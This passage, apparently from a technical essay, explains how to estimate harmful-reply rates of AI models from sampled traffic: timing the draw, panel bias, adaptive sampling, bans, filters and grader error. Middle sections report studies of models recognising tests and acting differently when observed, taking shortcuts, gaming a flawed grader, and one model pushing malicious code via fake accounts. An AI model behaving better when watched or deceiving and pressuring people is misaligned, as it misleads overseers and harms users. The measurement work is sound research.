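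If being sampled always changes the rate of harmful replies by the same proportion, the percentage trend is still accurate. A true rise from 100 to 120 would appear as a rise from 80 to 96, which is also 20%. But if a new model reacts more strongly to being sampled, the rate in the sample might fall from 80 to 60 while the rate elsewhere stays at 100. The company would then report a 25% improvement that users outside the sample had not received.

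The notation also assumes that reply i depends only on its own selection. In a conversation, sampling the second turn can change the reply in the tenth. When that is possible, the company should define the two outcomes by whether it sampled the whole conversation, or the whole account, rather than the single reply.

### Drawing the sample after the replies are logged

A company can avoid this problem by choosing the sample after the replies have been written. If it logs a week's replies and generates the random numbers the following Monday, being sampled cannot change a reply. Then Yᵢ(1) equals Yᵢ(0) for every reply, and the estimate is centred on the number of harmful replies that users received. This holds whether or not the model can recognise a test or users mind being watched.

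Only the random draw has to come after the reply. The company can compute a risk score earlier, because it does so for every reply, whether or not the reply later enters the sample. A safeguard that blocks some replies before the user sees them also causes no problem, provided it works the same way on all traffic. Apart from their replays, the large studies of ChatGPT and Claude traffic described earlier sampled stored conversations in this way.

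An account panel normally gives up this protection because the draw comes before the reply. The company chooses an account in January, for example, and grades the replies it receives in March. The permanent random numbers from the last section have the same weakness, since anyone with the key and the schedule could work out which accounts will be in the panel months from now. The company then has to rely on secrecy. If neither the user nor the system that generates replies has access to the panel list, the draw cannot affect a reply. That assumption is reasonable and engineers can check it, but it is a weaker safeguard than drawing the sample after the reply.

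A company can build its panel in retrospect. At the end of June, it could draw its selection window at random, then grade the April, May and June replies of the accounts that would have been in the panel each week. This would give the same overlap between weeks as a panel chosen in advance. A household survey can't do this because it would have to rely on people in June remembering whether they were looking for work in the second week of April. The company can only go back as far as its stored conversations do, and linking one person's replies across three months raises the same privacy concerns as any other account panel.

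### Where the dependence comes back

The company can wait until replies are logged to draw the sample only if it treats sampled conversations like all others until then. It must draw the sample before the reply if only sampled conversations show users a notice that staff may review them, or if it changes the model's instructions only in those conversations.

Asking for consent can also bias the estimate. A company that wants to follow individual accounts may have good reasons to ask people first. Those who agree will differ from those who refuse, and they may also write differently once they know someone could be reading. Suppose the rate of harmful outputs across the service is steady at 100 per 100,000. The people who join had a rate of 90 in the weeks before they joined, and their rate falls to 80 afterwards. If nothing else changed for them, half of the 20-point gap comes from who volunteered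 and half from their reaction to taking part. Weights could correct for the first half if the company knew each person's chance of volunteering, but it doesn't, and they can't correct for the second half. To measure the split, the company needs permission to grade conversations from before each person joined.

With replay, the reply always depends on sampling, because a replayed reply exists only if the company sampled its opening. Drawing the openings from a finished log doesn't change this. Yᵢ(1) is what the model writes in the replay environment, and Yᵢ(0) is what it would have written to a user on the live service. However, a company can observe both for a model it has already released. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own live conversations, the log held the Yᵢ(0) and the replay produced the Yᵢ(1). Each was one random reply, so a single pair means little,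 but the difference between the live and replay rates estimates how much the replay changes the result.

A different problem is that a model or its users may know that the company monitors traffic in general, without any sign that it has chosen a particular conversation. If the company announces that it reviews a random sample of conversations, and people become more careful, the rate might fall from 100 to 85 in all conversations, whether or not they are sampled. A sample drawn from the log would give 85 on average, which is the rate users experienced. The company would be wrong only if it attributed the fall to a model update released in the same week, or assumed that the rate would stay at 85 if the reviews stopped.

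### Unemployment rates by number of interviews

A household survey has to choose people before it measures them, because the interview is the measurement. The US Current Population Survey shows what can follow. Apart from chance, its eight groups should all give the same unemployment figure in any month. McIllece averaged their results from January 2003 to June 2022, with 1.000 standing for the average of all eight groups:

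| Interview | Unemployed | Employed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1.113 | 1.006 |
| 2nd | 1.053 | 1.006 |
| 3rd | 1.014 | 1.005 |
| 4th | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| 5th, after eight months out | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| 6th | 0.955 | 0.992 |
| 7th | 0.939 | 0.993 |
| 8th | 0.938 | 0.996 |

The survey counts 19% more unemployed people in first interviews than in eighth interviews. If the eight groups together give an unemployment rate of 5%, the first group's rate is about 5.5% and the eighth group's is 4.7%. That gap is nearly four times the monthly change of about 0.2 points that the survey was designed to detect. The count also recovers slightly after the eight-month break, then falls again.

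Statisticians call this *time-in-sample bias* or rotation group bias, and the best-known account is Barbara Bailar's 1975 paper. In her figures, which McIllece collects with later ones, the first-interview index for unemployment was 1.20 in 1968–1969 and 1.09 in 1970–1971. It was 1.09 again in 1978–1980. The survey's questions, weighting and interviewing technology have changed since then, but the index has stayed above 1.

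The pattern does not prove that interviews change people's answers, because dropout can produce it too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are unemployed and everyone answers the first interview. By the eighth, 80% of the unemployed and 90% of the others still answer. The measured unemployment rate falls from 5% to 40/(40 + 855), or 4.5%, although nobody's answer or employment status has changed. Here the chance of responding depends on the answer, and weighting would correct the rate if the agency knew each person's chance of still taking part. It has to estimate that chance from what it knows about households that didn't respond, which doesn't include whether anyone there was out of work that month.

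Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017), in *The evolution of rotation group bias*, separated dropout from the other causes by looking at households that had answered all eight interviews. The same households appear at every stage, so dropout can't create a difference between stages. In the full sample, the gap between early and late groups had grown over the decades, with a jump after the survey was redesigned in 1994. Among households that answered every time, the gap had stayed stable. Nonresponse also rose after the redesign, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that nonresponse is probably a significant reason for the growth.

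Even a stable gap in that group needs another explanation. People may change their answers once they learn which ones lead to more questions. The usual switch from a visit to telephone calls could also change answers, even if nobody tired of the survey. Both effects would alter the recorded value itself, which weights cannot correct.

Answers can also improve with repetition. In *Rotation Group Bias in Reporting of Household Purchases*, Bach and Eckman (2020) expected answers in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey to get worse, but found that people who had completed more interviews were more likely to report what a purchase had cost and less likely to round the figure. The number of purchases people reported and the average amount did not change. So a company that found a difference between new and old members of an account panel could not assume that the new members were right.

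### How the composite estimate makes the difference permanent

These differences can cancel in a plain average of the eight groups, but not in the AK composite estimator, which weights the groups unequally. Erkens (2017), in *Practical and Theoretical Considerations of Panel Effects*, gives a formula for the result when the differences stay constant. Let dᵢ be the amount by which the group at interview i is too high, and assume that the eight dᵢ add up to zero. The formula then reduces to

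bias = (4/3) × [K(d₄ + d₈) − (K − A)(d₁ + d₅)] / (1 − K).

Errors in only four of the eight groups affect the composite's change term. This term subtracts last month's figures for interviews 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 from this month's figures for interviews 2 to 4 and 6 to 8. The errors at interviews 2, 3, 6 and 7 cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The errors at interviews 4 and 8 are only added, and those at 1 and 5 are only subtracted. Since figures are low for the late groups and high for the new ones, both sets of errors push the estimate down.

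With 9 million unemployed people, each of the eight groups should contribute 1.125 million. Based on the indexes in the table, d₁ is about +127,000, d₄ is −12,000, d₅ is zero and d₈ is −70,000. For unemployment, K is 0.4 and A is 0.3, so the bias is about −101,000 people, or −1.1%.

Dividing by 1 − K accounts for the shortfall building up over time. In January 2003 the agency reset the composite to equal the plain estimate, so the shortfall started at zero. The formula implies that it would reach 61,000 after one month, 85,000 after two and 99,000 after four, then change little. This is close to what happened. McIllece shows that the composite for unemployment fell below the plain estimate within a few months and then stayed about 100,000 below it for two decades, apart from disturbances around the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic. For employment, where K is 0.7, the gap passed 200,000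 within months and widened further during the long recovery after the recession.

All of this assumes that the plain estimate is correct. McIllece considers that reasonable because the agency adjusts the estimate to independent population counts, but nobody can verify the assumption directly. In 1981 Huang and Ernst compared the composite with three candidates for the true figure, and it was lower than each of them: the first interview alone, all eight groups together, and all eight corrected with the results of repeat interviews.

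The differences between groups change over time, so they can bias the trend, which a constant shortfall would not do. Erkens finds that they were fairly stable before 1990 and then began to shift, which put some bias into the composite's six-month changes in employment. The effect on the trend also depends on whether the differences are fixed numbers of people, an assumption that Gary Solon challenged in 1986, or fixed percentages. If they are percentages, a rise in unemployment from 7 to 14 million increases the shortfall from about 79,000 to 158,000, and the composite understates the rise by 1.1%. That error is tolerable for unemployment, but nobody yet knows how large the differences would be for an AI panel or how quickly a new model would change them. This is another reason to start with the plain estimate.

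### What comparing new and old groups can reveal

Rotation at least lets the company detect time-in-sample bias. In a panel that never changed, all members would have been in it equally long, and any drift in their behaviour would look like a trend. With rotation, the company can compare groups that joined at different times, using data from the same week. If it uses a moving window of random numbers, each group is a random sample of the same accounts, so a lasting difference between groups must come from members leaving the panel or reacting to being in it.

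Two invented patterns show how far this check reaches, in harmful replies per 100,000:

| | 1st week in panel | 2nd week | 3rd week | 4th week | Accounts outside the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members relax over time | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Members never relax | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

In the top row, the groups' estimates disagree, so the company knows something is wrong. In the bottom row, the estimates agree perfectly but are all 20% too low. Agreement between groups therefore rules out only reactions that change with time in the panel.

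The check also needs a lot of data when harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 100 harmful replies per 100,000, a company needs about 352,000 graded replies in each of the two groups, and more if harmful replies cluster within accounts. A company grading 5,000 replies a week from each group would have to pool about 70 weeks of data and assume that the reaction stayed the same throughout.

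To find a reaction that all groups share, the company has to compare the panel with accounts that were never in it. A statistical agency can't do this because it has no answers from households it hasn't interviewed, but a company can draw ordinary replies from its log after the fact. The comparison is most necessary when a company recruited a panel because it had no permission to read other people's conversations. That company has no outside group to grade, unless an automated grader can process those conversations and release only totals.

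### How often models take a conversation for a test

The model, as well as the user, may react to being sampled. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 could recognise a test, using about 300,000 live conversations, 224,000 replayed ones and several conventional test sets. They gave each finished conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the conversation was real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the work.

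| | Live | Replayed | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector labels it a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The 5.38% of live conversations are false alarms. According to the team, many came from users who were informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. These false alarms don't bias a sample from the log, because even if the model answers a real user differently after taking them for a tester, that is still the reply the user received, and it has the same chance of selection as any other.

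The two left-hand columns give the relevant comparison for replay, and it is reassuring. The detector labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of live ones. Even if recognising a test prevented every harmful reply, and harm were otherwise equally common in labelled and unlabelled conversations, this difference would change the measured rate of harm by only 0.3%. The error could be much larger on a conventional test set, where the detector labels almost everything as a test.

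A replay can be inaccurate even when recognition rates are similar. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was about 21 times too low. The detector's answers also measure what the model can work out when asked, not what it was considering as it wrote. In the alignment tests designed to tempt models into scheming, the detector identified 99.99% of conversations, but the original model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 26.8%.

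### Recognising a test and acting differently

The bias from test awareness is roughly the share of sampled conversations that the model takes for tests only because of the sampling, multiplied by the change in its harmful-output rate in those conversations. If sampling makes the model take 40% of them for tests, and its rate in that 40% drops from 100 to 50 per 100,000, the measured rate is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 per 100,000. If it takes all of them for tests but behaves the same, there is no bias. The recognition rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a measurement is sound.

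*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in live use, on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests, so a company relying on those tests would have overestimated the problem. The common expectation that models behave better under observation therefore doesn't always hold. Some of the gap may come from differences in the situations, since the live decisions were comparable to the test ones but not identical.

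Their experiment avoids that difficulty because it changed only what the model was told. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, raising the rate when the stated purpose was correct and lowering it when the purpose was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning also had the largest gaps between tests and live use. OpenAI has begun to track this gap.

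A small experiment on Anthropic's models points to a stronger reaction in one of them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a task designed to tempt an agent into an improper shortcut and added one line, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, to some of the prompts:

| | Shortcuts without the line | Shortcuts with the line |
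| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The columns are estimates of Yᵢ(0) and Yᵢ(1), and they show how a change in reactivity distorts a trend. From one model to the next, shortcuts fell by 40% without the line and by 87% with it, so testing only with the line would have more than doubled the apparent improvement. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result comes from a single task, and peralice chose this line because it had been the most telling change to the prompt in earlier work. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate coding task with a flawed grader. The result with the added line need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since a line that mentions agent behaviour reveals part of the test's purpose.

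Anthropic's evaluation-awareness score combines recognising a test with reacting to it. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A score that high means the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing both, nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured rate.

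Leaving out harmful replies in which the model's reasoning mentions a test is risky, because those replies may still represent real behaviour. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran the test (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

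Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same rule suits a sample of live traffic, because the users are real regardless of what the model's reasoning contains. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 18 of every 100,000 live conversations. If all 18 were harmful, leaving them out would lower a harmful-output rate of 100 per 100,000 to about 82.

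## When earlier findings change later sampling

A company that grades replies every day will act on what it finds. If Monday's sample contains harmful replies in one language, the company will probably grade more replies in that language on Tuesday. It may also ban accounts, retrain the model or tighten a filter. Changing the sampling doesn't have to bias the estimates, but acting on users or the model is harder to reconcile with measurement, especially in a panel.

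### Why learning from past samples need not cause bias

Let Ŷₜ be the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the number of harmful replies on day t. It uses each reply's chance of selection given everything the company knew when that day's draw began.

By Tuesday, Monday's results are fixed, so Tuesday's probabilities are fixed numbers too and the usual proof applies. Averaged over Tuesday's draw, Ŷₜ equals the true total Yₜ. This holds for any results Monday could have had, so it also holds on average over all of them.

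The proof requires that the selection probabilities depend only on past data, that the company records them, and that they all stay above zero. An analyst who notices something alarming and adds twenty replies to the sample by hand breaks the second condition. Nobody knows how likely those replies were to be selected, so they belong in a separate file.

The weekly figure, Σ cₜŶₜ, combines the daily estimates. If the company fixes the weights cₜ in advance, the expected value of the weekly figure is Σ cₜYₜ, so it is also unbiased. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, prove the same result for experiments that shift participants towards the treatment that seems to be working. They point out that the result depends on dividing by a number fixed in advance.

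Pooling the raw grades breaks that rule. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 replies in a group are harmful, and the company grades 1,000 random replies from that group on Monday. On Tuesday it grades 100 more if it found no harm on Monday, and 1,000 more if it did. Dividing all the harmful replies by all the graded ones gives 85 per 100,000 on average. This is too low because when Monday's count is zero by chance, the company grades too few replies on Tuesday to correct it. The plain average of the two daily rates has an expected value of 100 per 100,000, which is the true rate.

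In a rotation panel, the company can also use earlier findings to decide which accounts to keep. For instance, it might keep every account with a harmful reply and a random half of the others. As in the doctorate survey, the weights then have to include each account's chance of being kept, which must be above zero.

### Dropping a group that looks clean

The condition that fails most easily is the one about staying above zero. Take a group with 500,000 replies a day, of which 50 are harmful, or one in 10,000. The company grades 1,000 of them on Monday. There is about a 90% chance that it finds nothing, and it may then decide to spend its grades elsewhere. The table compares dropping the group with keeping a minimum of 100 grades:

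| Monday's result | Chance | Tuesday's average estimate if the company drops clean groups | Tuesday's average estimate with a minimum of 100 grades | Standard error with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No harmful replies | 90.5% | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| At least one | 9.5% | 50 | 50 | 158 |
| Overall | | 4.8 | 50 | |

Without the minimum, Tuesday's expected estimate for the group is about a tenth of the true value. If the company applies the rule again on Tuesday, Wednesday's expected estimate is about a hundredth. The estimate for a dropped group also stays at zero even if a new jailbreak raises its harmful replies from 50 to 5,000. If the company graded 100 of the group's replies a day, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one harmful reply on the first day of the increase.

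Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that this bias makes the estimate fall short by exactly the total harm in whatever the sampler ignored. Their remedy is to have the sampler pick at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follow its selection rule. This works with any rule, even one that always picks the reply it ranks highest. Pinterest sets a small minimum on its sampling weights for the same purpose. A minimum removes the bias, but the estimate can still be too imprecise to use. A standard error of 500 on a true value of 50 is useless for that group, so the company should set the minimum according to the precision it needs.

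### Errors that are uncorrelated but not independent

Whatever Monday's results, Tuesday's error Ŷ₂ − Y₂ averages zero. Monday's error Ŷ₁ − Y₁ is a fixed number once those results are known, so the product of the two errors also averages zero. The errors of fresh daily samples are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

Monday's result does affect the size of Tuesday's error. In the table, finding one harmful reply on Monday cuts Tuesday's standard error from 500 to 158. Tuesday's own interval can still use the usual formula, since the design is an ordinary one once Monday is over. Combining days is harder because the combined estimate is a mixture of precise and imprecise cases and may not follow a normal distribution.

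More data doesn't necessarily make the weighted estimates normally distributed. Hadad and colleagues simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. They split the first half of the observations evenly, then gave 90% of the second half to whichever treatment looked better. Even with a million observations, the inverse-probability-weighted estimates were right on average but did not follow a normal distribution. The treatment that looked worse early got few later observations, each with a large weight, so its estimate was less precise than the other treatment's.

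They reweight the observations so that the total variance becomes predictable. The simplest version weights each observation's contribution in proportion to the square root of its selection probability. This introduces a small bias that vanishes in large samples, and in simulations the resulting intervals had roughly the right coverage. The method requires known selection probabilities that don't shrink too quickly. It also assumes that the outcomes have the same distribution throughout, which is unrealistic for AI traffic. If the harmful-output rate changes during the week, the reweighted average gives too much weight to the days with more grading.

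### Stopping early and trusting quiet days

Suppose the company in the pooling example stops and reports a rate of zero if it finds no harm on Monday, but grades another 1,000 replies if it finds any. Its reported rate then averages 82 per 100,000 instead of 100. Each day's estimate is unbiased, but the company stops only when Monday's estimate is zero, which biases the reported rate downward.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem. A company that tests for a change at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. If it plans the ten tests in advance, it can run each at the 0.5% level, which makes the intervals about 43% wider.

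If nobody knows in advance when grading will stop, the company can use a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after every batch. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true value. Hadad and colleagues tested one such method and found it valid at any stopping time but often wide. It needs a known limit on the outcomes or on their variance. For weighted grades, that limit depends on the largest possible weight, so a very low minimum sampling probability makes the intervals very wide. If the company stops when the results look good, the intervals stay valid, but the estimate at their centre is still biased.

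Weighting days by their estimated precision causes bias even if the sampling never adapts. Suppose the company grades 10,000 random replies a day and finds 2 harmful ones on Monday and 6 on Tuesday. For a rare event, the estimated variance is roughly proportional to the count, so Monday appears three times as precise. Weighting the days 3/4 and 1/4 gives an average of 3, while the plain average is 4. A day with no harmful replies would have an estimated variance of zero and get all the weight.

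Fixed weights avoid this with little added variance. Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, combine a series of uncorrelated, unbiased estimates that become more precise as the sampler learns, weighting the k-th estimate in proportion to √k. If the variance of the k-th estimate is proportional to k^(−y), for any y between 0 and 1, the combined estimate has at most 12.5% more variance than it would with the best possible weights. The estimates must all be of the same quantity, so for a changing rate it is simpler to weight each day by its number of replies.

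### Letting each grade guide the next

The company could also update its sampling after every grade instead of every day. Ordinary Horvitz-Thompson weights then become impractical, because a reply's overall chance of selection depends on every sequence of grades that could have occurred, including grades for replies that nobody read.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by using only the probability at the moment of each draw. At each step, their basic estimator counts the harmful replies found so far and adds y/q for the new one, where q was its chance of being the next pick. In the log of six replies introduced earlier, replies 3 and 6 are harmful. If the first draw selects reply 3, which had a 40% chance, the estimate is 1/0.4 = 2.5 harmful replies. If the second draw selects reply 1, which is harmless, the estimate is 1 + 0 = 1. The two estimates average 1.75, and the true number is 2.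 Each estimate is unbiased given the earlier draws. The basic version gives early draws too much influence, so the team also derived a version with more even weights and, under a mild condition, lower variance.

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used the second version to measure the errors of image classifiers. It needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier image collections and about half as many on the hardest. Without the weights, the estimates overstated the error because the sampler selected difficult images more often. For one classifier trained on only 250 images, choosing test images by the classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than choosing at random, while using a different kind of model to choose them worked much better. An AI company should therefore be wary of letting a model choose which of its own replies to check. The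 method assumes that the model under test doesn't change during the evaluation.

*Active inference* uses predictions in the estimate as well as in the sampling. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start with a prediction f for every unit, grade mostly where f is uncertain, and correct the predictions with the weighted errors. With π as the chance of grading, each unit contributes

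f + (y − f)/π if graded, and f if not.

Suppose a harmful reply has a predicted value of 0.02 and a 10% chance of being graded. It contributes 0.02 + 0.98/0.1 = 9.82 when graded and 0.02 otherwise, which averages 1. A harmless reply with the same prediction and chance of being graded averages 0. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. When every reply has the same chance of being graded, this method becomes prediction-powered inference.

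In some experiments, active statistical inference needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. This gain depends on knowing where the predictions are likely to be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and proposes a more cautious sampling rule. If the predictions change as grades arrive, the usual confidence intervals are valid only if the predictions and the sampling rule eventually stabilize.

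The results for rare events are discouraging. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) developed an adaptive method that treats the population as fixed, draws each unit from those still ungraded, and spreads half of each draw's probability evenly across them. They tested it on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223, or about 0.16%, were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, its 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 65% of the time, compared with 63% and 82% for two other adaptive methods and 92% for uniform sampling.

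The fraud rate is close to the harmful-output rates in earlier examples. The prediction model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these frauds underestimated both the rate and the uncertainty. The uniform half of the sampling kept the estimate unbiased but did not make the intervals reliable.

The method beat random sampling at every budget on two collections of test questions for language models, but wrong answers to such questions are much more common than harmful replies. It was less efficient than random sampling on two of the other datasets, where it improved when the team stopped updating the predictions after each grade. For a harmful-output rate near 100 per 100,000, a company would probably do better to change its sampling rule once a week and keep plenty of grades for low-scoring replies.

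### Banning accounts found in the panel

The methods above change only which replies the company reads. Banning an account because of a graded reply also changes the traffic. Suppose a service has a million accounts, each receiving 100 replies a week. Ten thousand of the accounts belong to people who misuse the service, and each of those accounts receives 10 harmful replies a week, so the overall rate is 100 harmful replies per 100,000. A panel of 1,000 accounts includes 10 misusers on average, and the company finds and bans 8 of them after the first week.

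| | Panel | Whole service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misusers in week 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Misusers in week 2 | 2 | 9,992 |
| Harmful replies per 100,000, week 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful replies per 100,000, week 2 | 20 | 99.9 |

The panel shows an 80% improvement that hardly any users experienced, because each banned account represented about a thousand others that are still active. This is another case where selection changes later replies, and the original weights can't correct for it.

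Rotation limits the bias from banning misusers in the panel. If accounts stay for four weeks and the company bans 80% of the remaining misusers in the panel each week, the groups in their first to fourth weeks have rates of about 100, 20, 4 and 1. The average across the panel is 31. The group in its first week still gives an unbiased estimate, and the company would notice the problem from the steep fall in rates between groups.

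Fresh weekly samples from the whole log don't have this bias. Banning the owners of ten graded replies would slightly reduce harm across the service, and the next sample would reflect that. Tax authorities similarly audit returns that people have already filed. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Internal Revenue Service on a single adaptive system to recover unpaid tax and estimate how much people underreport. Versions that aimed more at revenue tended to audit fewer returns that needed no correction. An accurate estimate needs some of those audits, just as the company needs to grade some low-scoring replies.

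### Grades that train the model, and filters that block its replies

If a company trains its next model on graded replies, which are useful training data, a fresh sample of the new model's live replies still gives an unbiased estimate of its failure rate, but replaying the old conversation openings may not. Suppose the old model failed on 100 of 100,000 openings and the company trains the new model on those failures. The new model might fail on 20 of the same openings but on 90 of a fresh 100,000. Farquhar and colleagues call this overfitting bias, and their weights don't remove it. The company should keep openings it will use to compare models out of training.

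A company can safely use grades to retrain the risk classifier that sets later sampling probabilities, as long as it keeps the probabilities it actually used for each old sample. When Pinterest updates its classifier, Dobi and colleagues run the measurement with both the new and the old scores and check that the estimates agree. So far, the updates have slightly changed the width of the intervals but not the level of the estimates.

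Using the same classifier to block replies changes what the estimate measures. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful replies per 100,000 and the classifier blocks 60 of them, so users receive 40. If the next model produces 200 and the classifier blocks 160, users still receive 40. A sample of delivered replies correctly shows no change for users, even though the model now produces twice as many harmful replies. To measure that increase, the company also has to log the blocked replies and grade a sample of them.

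Blocking also makes the remaining harm harder to measure. In the million-reply example, the classifier flagged 600 of the 1,000 harmful replies. If the company blocks everything flagged, the 400 that remain are all unflagged, so the flag can no longer guide the sampling. An estimate from a random sample of 10,000 delivered replies would have a standard error of about 198, about half the true number. Before blocking, with the best split of the sample between flagged and unflagged replies, the standard error was about 22% of the total.

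The score-based shortcut that Xu and colleagues describe would be even riskier, because harmful replies with low scores would get past the filter and also barely raise the estimate.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models whose use changes the data they predict. In its example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Suppose the default rate is 8% plus a fifth of the rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 8%, 9.6% default. Updating the prediction to 9.6% raises the default rate to 9.92%, and further updates approach 10%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the measure of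 error is smooth and strongly convex and changing the model doesn't change the data too much, but that it may never converge otherwise.

In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, D(θ) is the data that results from deploying model θ. A replay measures a new model θ′'s rate of harmful outputs on D(θ), but after the release users will experience its rate on D(θ′). *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops inference methods for repeated retraining when each deployment changes the data. But the theory of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, and AI traffic changes for many reasons besides the choice of model.

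### Keeping measurement apart from enforcement

The usual remedy for bias from bans is to keep the measurement sample away from the staff and systems that act on users. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest takes no action against content or users based on labels from the measurement sample. The separation isn't complete, because experts study widely seen violations that recur from day to day, and any new kinds of threat they identify can inform enforcement.

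Under strict separation, a grader at an AI company could read a conversation in which someone is planning an attack, or in which the model is encouraging a suicidal teenager, and do nothing. Few people would accept that to get a cleaner trend. If the company draws a fresh sample each week, it has little reason to hold back, because acting on a few accounts barely affects the next estimate.

The conflict is worse with a panel. If the company drew the panel after the weeks it covers, bans based on the panel's grades could not affect those weeks. But if it drew an April-to-June panel at the end of June, graders could find a dangerous conversation almost three months late. The normal safety systems would still be running, but they would already have missed that conversation.

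A better compromise is to monitor the panel in real time, act on serious cases immediately and record every intervention. If the company in the earlier example bans only the most dangerous of the ten misusers in its panel, the panel's rate falls from 100 to about 90 per 100,000. The right figure is 100 if the account would otherwise have continued unchanged, or 90 if the normal systems would have banned it that week anyway. The company can publish both figures and use accounts that have just entered the panel as a separate check.

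## Errors made by the grader

Horvitz-Thompson weights account for each reply's chance of selection, πᵢ, but don't correct the grader's errors. Let gᵢ be 1 if the grader calls reply i harmful and 0 otherwise. Then Σ gᵢ/πᵢ over the sample is a design-unbiased estimate of Σ gᵢ over the whole log, which is the number of replies the grader would call harmful if it read them all. Grading more replies tends to bring the estimate closer to that number, but that number may be far from the number of replies that are actually harmful.

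Two error rates determine the gap. The grader's *sensitivity*, r, is the share of harmful replies that it calls harmful. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless replies that it calls harmful. If the true harmful-output rate is θ, the grader correctly flags a share rθ of all replies and wrongly flags a share f(1 − θ), so the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies are harmful:

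| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Measured rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0 | 90 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 190 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 150 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 |

In the third row, the grader correctly labels 99.9% of harmless replies, but the measured rate is still nearly double the true rate because there are 999 harmless replies for every harmful one. More than half of the replies the grader flags are harmless. In the second row, the two kinds of error happen to cancel.

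Missed harm can only pull the measured rate towards zero, but false positives can multiply it many times. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's grading prompts to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. They add that false positives are rarely innocuous and that most fall close to the policy line. An inflated rate therefore still reflects something users may dislike, but it no longer measures what the written policy defines.

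False positives also make changes harder to detect. If the true rate rises from 100 to 120 and the grader's error rates stay as in the third row, the measured rate rises from 190 to 208, an increase of 9% instead of 20%. Detecting the rise with simple random samples then takes about 963,000 grades per period instead of 431,000.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the company knows r and f, it can work backwards. Writing m for the measured rate, m = f + (r − f)θ, and solving for θ gives

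θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening tests. With m at 190 per 100,000, r at 0.9 and f at 0.001, it returns 100 per 100,000.

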